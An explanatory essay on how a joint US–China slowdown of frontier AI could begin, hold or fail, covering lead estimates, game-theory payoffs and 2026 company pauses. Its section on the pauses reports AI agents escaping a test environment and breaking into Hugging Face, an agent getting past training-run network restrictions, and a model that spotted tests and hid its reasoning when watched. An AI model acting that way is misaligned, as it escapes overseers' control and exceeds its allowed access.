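# How a joint US–China slowdown of frontier AI could come about, hold or fail

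## What a joint slowdown is, and three ways it could start

A joint slowdown of frontier AI is a period in which developers in both the United States and China build their most capable AI systems much more slowly than they could. American developers have led the field since 2023 and Chinese developers follow closest, so a slowdown in these two countries would cover most of the work that matters. Supporters want time for safety research and for laws to catch up. Critics say everyone would forgo the benefits of faster progress, and that one side might promise restraint and then race ahead in secret.

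As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue on AI risks and an agreed channel for serious incidents. The White House announced both after a September summit, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government is known to have committed to slowing down.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and compute

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. The definition includes that work because a company that withholds a finished model from the public while training the next one delays a product without slowing frontier development.

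*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. But Berkowitz wrote that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed at the summit to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, including systems already on sale.

*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A newer chip that does three times the work of an H100 counts as three.

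Developers also need algorithms, data and skilled people, but governments find those much harder to control. People can share an algorithm across a border in a conversation, and anyone with access to a dataset can copy it without the owner noticing. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a handful of firms design and make, so a government can ask those firms how many they sold and to whom, and can forbid further sales. The buildings that house the chips are large, draw enormous amounts of power and take time to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, and around four months as the fastest that anyone has yet finished a frontier facility.

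Withholding chips also constrains China, at least for now. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China is held back by its limited supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as a hidden advantage, but Qian argues that power does not make up for missing hardware and that a slowdown would not let China turn its spare electricity into useful compute.

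It is less certain how much a government could achieve by controlling compute. Readers disagreed about this when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 proposal for a verified US–China slowdown. One objected that open research would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would then protect nobody. Another answered that, by their own estimate, roughly 90% of progress in algorithms itself depends on large amounts of compute. If that is about right, limiting chips also slows the discovery of better algorithms, but if it is badly wrong, the limits will work only for a while.

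### Slowdown, pause and ban

In a slowdown, AI progress continues at a reduced rate, while in a pause it stops temporarily. Unlike either, a permanent ban sets no date or condition for work to resume.

A slowdown, unlike a pause, lets development continue. One example is a cap on the compute a developer may use to train one model. Finke argues that even a cap below what companies commonly use would not halt development, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. The parties can also phase out such a cap by raising it in steps as agreed conditions are met, until it is so high that the agreement has in effect ended.

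Most proposals foresee an end of this kind, since a slowdown forgoes more benefits the longer it lasts. Some authors think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level of capability, and an agreement based on that view would have no clause for ending it. Negotiators who want such a clause would find few precedents. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

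Whether developers are moving "well below the speed they could reach" is hard to measure, because nobody observes what they would otherwise have done. A developer short of money or ideas can look restrained.

### One test for three scenarios

A joint slowdown could start in three ways, and a single question sorts them: why does each party slow?

- **Voluntary restraint:** it slows by its own choice, with no binding promise from the rival.
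- **Forced slowdown:** it slows because someone else cuts off its inputs, threatens it or attacks it, or because a government compels its own companies.
- **Negotiated cooperation:** it slows in exchange for the rival's promise to slow, on agreed terms and with checks.

Stated motives are a poor guide to which kind of slowdown is happening, because a company forced to pause will still call its pause responsible. A slowdown is forced if the party would speed up again without the pressure, and negotiated if it would speed up again without its rival's promise. A party that would stay slow in both cases is restraining itself. This test applies to whoever would otherwise be building the next model, usually a company, and the result may differ between the United States and China.

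If Congress caps the size of training runs and Beijing passes a similar law a year later, the slowdown is forced, because developers in both countries are slowing under compulsion from their own governments. But the governments have promised each other nothing. Washington could repeal its cap at any time without breaking its word, so the arrangement is about as durable as voluntary restraint. For the first year only the United States slows, and whether the slowdown becomes joint depends on a Chinese decision that Washington does not control. If Beijing copied the law because the two governments had quietly agreed that it would, the slowdown counts as negotiated.

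On their own, American export controls on advanced chips force one country to slow down while the other continues at full speed. They could lead to a negotiated joint slowdown if Washington offered to relax them and both countries agreed to cap frontier training, each in return for the other's promise. The slowdown would still count as negotiated even though China agreed to talks under pressure. If the United States instead relaxed the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint but kept racing, the two would have a bargain, but only China would slow down. Either deal has a drawback, because the chips China gained would let it move faster if it later abandoned the agreement.

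Companies may also stop training because a strict bill is moving through the legislature. Although the choice is legally theirs, the pause is forced if they would start again once the bill was withdrawn. It is voluntary if fear of their own models would have made them stop anyway. Real pauses will probably have both causes, and the people involved may not know how much each contributed. Either way, the pause slows only the country where the bill is pending, and perhaps only some of the companies there.

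Pressure could slow both countries at once if each government credibly threatened to sabotage the other's most advanced project. An investment crash might also slow both, but neither would be deliberately holding back, and none of the three scenarios covers it.

### How far apart the two countries are

The incentives to slow depend heavily on which country is ahead and by how much. The *lead* is the number of months since that country reached the capability its rival has now.

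Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lead this way. It combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was the time Chinese developers took to pass OpenAI's GPT-4, which they did in May 2024.

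Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is a hint that China's lag shrank in 2026, but it doesn't measure that lag, because it compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But American companies publish open-weight models too, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed.

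The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from exam scoring that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. On tests DeepSeek chose, the model had looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results and included two that it describes as held out and uncontaminated, which is good reason to prefer its figure.

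The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda and noted that an independent index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, shows a fairly steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. This is a fair objection to CAISI's trend, but it weakens its eight-month estimate less, because that figure is within a month of Epoch AI's average.

The gap can look far smaller when it isn't measured in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. Both kinds of figure can be correct, because many months of progress add only a few points near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics, against 100% for OpenAI's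 GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on rewriting software tools in another programming language.

Something similar happened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad public ranking, and suggested that the six-to-12-month lead American policymakers relied on might be gone. A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing exploits, it never gained the ability to run its own code on a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.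 These preliminary results cover a single skill and don't measure the lag in months, but they are hard to reconcile with an erased lead.

The lag in cyber capabilities seems to have been shorter than eight months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber work as of June, had similar cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The Decoder reported that the British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models in general, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

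The newest figure is from 27 November, when Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed cited pressure on Chinese developers from export controls and from a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a rival's outputs.

These independent estimates for 2026 all fall between four and nine months, and seven is a reasonable figure to use. However, the tests mostly compare released models, and developers in either country may have stronger ones in-house. China also would not necessarily catch up seven months after the United States stopped. How long it took would depend on how much of China's speed comes from following the United States.

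### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional probabilities

A scenario works through one way events could go, so that a reader can see what would have to be true at each step, whereas a forecast puts a probability on an event. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Someone can think this unlikely and still want governments to attempt it. Detailed scenarios can mislead. Each added step makes the story more vivid but less probable, because every step has to happen.

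A set of scenarios can still feed a forecast. The forecaster first makes them exclusive, with a rule for mixed cases (whichever path started first, say), and adds a branch in which no path starts. Each path then needs two numbers: the chance that it starts by some date, and the chance that, once started, it slows both countries for at least a year. The second is a conditional probability. The total is

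P(joint slowdown) = Σ P(path starts) × P(joint slowdown | path starts)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that voluntary restraint has a 20% chance of starting and, if it starts, a 5% chance of slowing both countries. Suppose the same two figures are 30% and 10% for a forced slowdown, and 10% and 50% for a negotiated one. Multiplying each pair gives 1%, 3% and 5%, which add up to a 9% chance of a joint slowdown. If a joint slowdown did happen, the chance that it came through negotiation would be five in nine, even though negotiation was the path least likely to start.

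Splitting the total like this shows where two people disagree, even if they arrive at the same low total. One may doubt that the governments would ever sign, and the other that a signed agreement would hold. The conditional numbers are easy to get wrong, though. An estimate of whether an agreement would hold has to be about the governments that would sign one. They would probably have had some reason to sign, such as a serious accident or a shared fright, so it is a mistake to picture today's governments signing tomorrow.

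## What each country gains by slowing, and how long the leader can slow alone

A government deciding whether to slow its AI developers has to guess what its rival will do. If each of two countries can either hold back or advance, there are four possible outcomes. Game theorists give each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a country values it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
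| **Country holds back** | C (both hold back) | S (it holds back alone) |
| **Country advances** | T (it advances alone) | R (both race) |

Both countries would presumably rather hold back together than race, so C is above R. A country whose rival is advancing anyway would usually rather race than fall behind, so R is above S. It is harder to tell whether T is above C. If China were holding back, Washington might prefer to hold back as well, or it might prefer to use the opportunity to get further ahead.

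If T is higher than C, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with R, although both could have had C. If C is higher, the game is a *trust dilemma*. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects the other to do.

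Agreements fail for different reasons in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust doesn't help, because a government that is sure of its rival's restraint gains most by advancing alone. A promise will hold only if something makes cheating less attractive, such as a good chance that the rival will notice and restart. In a trust dilemma, neither government wants to cheat a rival who complies, but fear caused by a false rumour of a secret project could start a race that neither wanted. If Washington voluntarily slowed first and Beijing believed it, Beijing would slow too in a trust dilemma but press ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

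### One economist's numbers

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out all four payoffs for an example. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The two countries split that control equally if both race or both hold back. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything either country values is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times what the country would then have, minus the cost:

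- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country would gain 1.5 by moving from a race to joint restraint, with 0.9 coming from lower catastrophe risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. But a country whose rival holds back can gain another 0.7 by advancing. T is therefore above C, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, and without any monitoring both countries would advance.

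These inputs are illustrative, and Gan, the economist who chose them, writes that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. If control were worth less than twice as much as survival, instead of four times as much, a country in this example would hold back even while its rival advanced.

### How beliefs about risk change the game

Gan keeps the risk of advancing alone at 20%, but a more worried government can put its own figure into his formula. If p is that risk, then

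T = 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8

C, the payoff when both countries hold back, stays at 2.5 whatever the risk p is, because nobody advances. T, the payoff for getting ahead while the rival holds back, falls to 2.5 when p reaches 34%. Above that, a country would rather hold back with its rival than get ahead of it, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The threshold depends on how much the government wants control. A government that valued control at 8 instead of 4 would prefer holding back together only if it believed the risk was above 43%.

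Gan also assumes that two projects are at least as dangerous as one, so p, the risk from a single project, can't exceed the 40% risk of a race. If only p rises, the trust dilemma therefore holds only between 34% and 40%. But a government that feared a single project that much would probably also put the risk of a race above 40%. If the two risks are equal and rise together, the trust dilemma extends to 70%. Above 70%, a country would hold back whatever its rival did.

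Even in a trust dilemma, a country needs to be confident enough that its rival will show restraint. The minimum probability it needs is (R − S) / (R − S + C − T). The last column below gives this minimum for several pairs of risks, with C fixed at 2.5.

| Risk if one advances | Risk if both race | T | R | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Even certainty is too little |
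| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13% |

So being just past the threshold doesn't help much. At a 40% risk, two governments would still race if each thought the other only 60% likely to hold back, even though both would prefer not to.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose Washington puts both risks at 50% while Beijing accepts Gan's original figures. Beijing will then advance whatever Washington does. Washington can predict this, so it races too. Restraint requires both governments to be worried, so the less worried one decides the outcome. More evidence of danger is therefore most useful in the country that is less convinced of the danger.

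Greater fear of a race doesn't always help a slowdown, though. If the risk from a race rises above 53% while the risk from one country advancing alone stays at 20%, a country whose rival is advancing would rather stay behind than join in. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. That country can't credibly threaten to restart if its rival cheats, since both sides know that restarting would leave it worse off.

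### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that C really is above T for superintelligence. It starts from two beliefs held by people who want America to race: that whoever builds superintelligence first gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally and care above all about survival. It argues that if both are true, winning the race is also extremely dangerous.

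A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres before the project finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It could give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over the enemy.

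For the game to be a trust dilemma, these dangers have to lower T and not only R. Some of them do, because a country that advances alone still builds something it may not be able to control and still gives its rival a reason to attack. But part of the danger comes from haste, and a country whose rival is holding back can be more careful. The concentration of power should alarm citizens, but it is less of a deterrent to the leaders who decide whether to advance, because they may expect to hold that power themselves.

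In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, mutual restraint gives each state a payoff of 10 and a race gives each 1. A state that advances alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion follows from the large gap between 10 and 2, which they chose for illustration. With Gan's figures and the risk raised to 40%, the threshold is 67%.

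In another, much less comforting example, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control that threatens everyone. A government that cares only about survival would then go ahead, because building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of ruin, compared with 20% for holding back. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too.

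The two examples differ so much partly because they make different assumptions about how bad a government considers defeat. If defeat is as bad as extinction, even a small chance that the rival advances is enough to start a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, lets the winner's advantage vary from 0 to 1. When the advantage is small, losing is far from the worst outcome, and the danger of an uncontrolled system can outweigh the benefit of a risky win. In that model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, compared with Gan's 40%.

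Companies can face the same choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms can't observe one another well, this becomes a war of attrition, and even very frightened developers may keep going for a while after they would all prefer to stop.

### Does a close race make restraint easier?

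Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the two countries have more reason to cooperate when neither has a large lead. They compare the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running might make sense for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent is ten miles away, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

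They discuss one complication, a race with *momentum*, in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. AI might be like this if better AI speeds up work on its successors. A country already ahead then has good reason to push harder. But two countries that are level still gain little from their first efforts to pull away, and each can cancel the other's efforts by matching them.

Gan's payoffs give a different result because a joint pause in his example freezes the existing order. Suppose the leader expects 60% of the control instead of half, whether both countries race or both pause. Its gain from joint restraint rises from 1.5 to 1.62, and the follower's falls to 1.38. The leader would then prefer joint restraint to advancing alone if it put the risk above 27%, and the follower if it put the risk above 41%. A clear lead can therefore make the leader easier to persuade and the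 follower harder. Under Goldstein and Salib's truce, a lead would have the opposite effect, because the leader would give up its prize. Each country's willingness to slow therefore depends heavily on whether a slowdown would preserve America's lead or let China catch up, and the two governments will want different outcomes.

Without an agreement, a close race makes both countries less safe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can go faster by spending less on safety, where a disaster would harm both. If the states can see that they are far apart, the laggard gains little by neglecting safety, and the leader has room to be careful. Both sacrifice safety to win if they can see that they are close.

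How much safety the states sacrifice depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If the better performer always wins, the leader chooses full safety only when its capability advantage, in the model's units, is at least as large as *enmity*, the cost of losing to a rival who succeeds. With an advantage half as large as enmity, it accepts a 50% chance that winning ends in disaster. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so both states take fewer risks. Except in highly decisive races, the states are also safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

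Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers with two American reactions to the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that the two countries were close. He then revived a delayed programme, and the first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik. The second reaction was to an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built rapidly in response. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles against their own 40.

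Both cases fit the model, but the paper uses them as illustrations, so they don't test it. They suggest that a report of China drawing level, like those about Kimi K3 in July, could do harm even if it was inaccurate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, adds a reason for the leader to stay ahead: if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

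### How long the leader could stop

Part of the follower's progress comes from *diffusion*, meaning what it gets from the leader's published work, products, staff or stolen secrets. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

Gan's derivation begins with the gap in capability, G. After the leader stops, the follower closes the gap at speed a + dG. Here a is the speed of its own research, and d is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a and d stay constant and the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the gap reaches zero after

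T* = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time in months and is unrelated to the payoff T. The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

To find u, Gan works backwards from two estimates. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its speed was a + dG₀, so the lead was G₀ / (a + dG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves a formula with only u in it:

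T* / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The two estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion would then supply about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt and close around 13% of the remaining gap each month.

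With these numbers, the follower covers more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. By then it is moving at less than half its original speed, so the rest takes another six months. If diffusion were half as strong, with d at 6.6% and u at about 2, catching up would take about 16 months.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. Halving diffusion then gives only 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter gives 13.5. Reducing either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. The larger cuts don't show that guarding secrets is better than restricting chips, because they differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

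The 80% follows from the AI Futures Project's guess of a year for the catch-up time, so it isn't evidence that China depends on American work. It also changes a lot with the lead. Gan finds that, with the same catch-up time, an eight-month lead implies 58% and a four-month lead implies 94%. The formula is more useful for working out the catch-up time, which the next table gives in months for leads across the range of estimates for 2026.

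| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 14.1 | 18.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 17.9 | 23.0 |

If the United States halted alone, China could therefore take from four months to almost two years to catch up. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed that the American lead was seven months.

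### How slowly the leader could go

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if its new speed, v, is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research without copying. Each month the leader adds v to the gap G and the follower removes a + dG, where dG comes from copying, so the gap drifts towards (v − a) / d. If v is below a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes first.

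With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, that minimum is only about a fifth of the leader's original speed. If the leader went at half speed, the gap would settle at a little over a third of its original size. The follower would then have so little to copy that it would also slow to half speed. So an American slowdown could slow China without China's consent, which is one of the AI Futures Project's arguments for slowing first. This wouldn't fully be a joint slowdown, because China would still be going as fast as it could.

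This reduces the leader's safety margin. If the leader halted completely after a long period at half speed, the follower would draw level in less than seven months, instead of 12. A leader that cut its speed to a tenth would fall behind after about 16 months.

Gan's full model has an even lower minimum. In it, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, at equal capability and on the same date. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader could stay ahead with 0.86% of its compute in capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. A government would be unwise to plan around such a small number, because it depends on both the assumed square-root relationship and the assumed diffusion, and a leader at the minimum would have almost no time to react if either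 assumption were wrong.

A follower that overtakes the leader might still not win, because once in front it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slower research. In Gan's calibration, a leader that stayed paused for 36 months while its rival advanced would fall behind and then recover. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in about month 40. The catch-up time therefore strictly limits how long the leader can pause alone only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for an attack or for blackmail.

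### How much China's progress depends on American work

The AI Futures Project says that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Its staff follow the field closely, but they give no data for this judgement. The best-known specific accusation is OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek distilled its GPT-4o model. When Goldstein and Salib wrote about the claim in March 2025, OpenAI had not published its evidence. They pointed out that the claim, if true, cast doubt on whether leading Chinese companies could build state-of-the-art models from scratch. But they also credited DeepSeek with impressive cost reductions, which are progress of its own.

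Chinese developers' smaller supply of chips also suggests that their own research is slower. Anthropic claims that democracies hold a "substantial lead" in compute, though it competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in policies that hold them back. Better efficiency could make up for fewer chips, but *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds no strong evidence of an efficiency advantage in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. It describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which the country works to catch up in chip production and expects to do best in applying AI.

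The history of the lag does not settle whether China mostly copies American models. China stayed about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, even as American models improved quickly. This could be because China mostly copied, or because the two countries' own research sped up at the same rate.

We might learn more from the current crackdown on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind, as November's warning of a nine-month lag suggested they may, that would be some evidence that copying mattered. But export controls slow China's own research at the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

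In Gan's formula, diffusion closes the same fraction of the gap every month. This is plausible for published research and perhaps for distillation, but theft can happen all at once. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival who stole a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could close much of the gap quickly and at little cost. If that happened during an American halt, most of the expected year would be lost immediately.

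The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a hostile state. It concludes that if the United States races to superhuman AI with its present security, China may have the same system almost immediately. If the United States slows down and spends the time on security, it might reach that level later but with a larger lead.

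## Voluntary restraint by companies and governments

A leader may be able to slow down for a while without losing its lead, but a voluntary slowdown requires one developer to slow first. Its American rivals must then match it instead of taking its customers, the US government must let the slowdown stand, and Chinese developers must slow too instead of closing the gap. Neither country has promised the other that it will slow, so each party needs its own reasons to join. American companies took the first of these steps several times in 2026.

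### What the pauses stopped

In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. In August, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

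OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and the pause didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Safety testers found that around half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning once it learned that someone was reading. Rodriguez writes that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A second pause followed in September, after an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run. OpenAI said it would suspend other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

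By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Testing and serving such a model requires the kind of work OpenAI had suspended, so the September pause can't still have been in full force. We can't tell from the release when training resumed, or whether all of it has.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It took a larger step on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wants to protect its model weights better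 against theft and to improve *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable.

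The 14-day waiting period may matter more than the six-week pretraining delay that made the headlines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effects of the waiting period add up because it applies to each new model. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland would expect it to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

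These delays are small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. A few weeks before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated from internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, a year at that speed would still bring about 77% more progress than the year before.

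Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knew the original date, and only it will decide when its security is good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, does offer some indirect evidence, because it already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

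### What rivals matched

Employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow down together before their employers did. In July they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted these tools built with international coordination. OpenAI endorsed the letter, but its statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need to slow "at some point in the future". Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

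On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that restraint was needed now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

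He proposed three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on among themselves, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals.

Within two days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to admit evaluators too. He said OpenAI had begun preparing a *safety case*, a written argument that it is safe to proceed, before any training run it expects to raise capabilities a lot. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was right. None of them announced that his company would train more slowly, and Altman added that talking about pace did not mean talking about stopping.

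Even the evaluator pledge has weakened in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that good practices spread through hiring. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for the use of outside evaluators, which requires little sacrifice from a rival and may help it hire. It is less plausible for a slowdown, because a rival gains ground by not slowing down.

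The events of November fit this pattern. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that, a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. OpenAI didn't postpone a training run. Its GPT-6.2 Astra had just matched Anthropic's best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google had also released new models.

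It is too early to say whether Anthropic will lose customers. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell, and the postponed model would not have gone on sale for some time anyway. Any commercial cost will probably appear in 2027, when rivals that kept to their schedules release the models they are training now.

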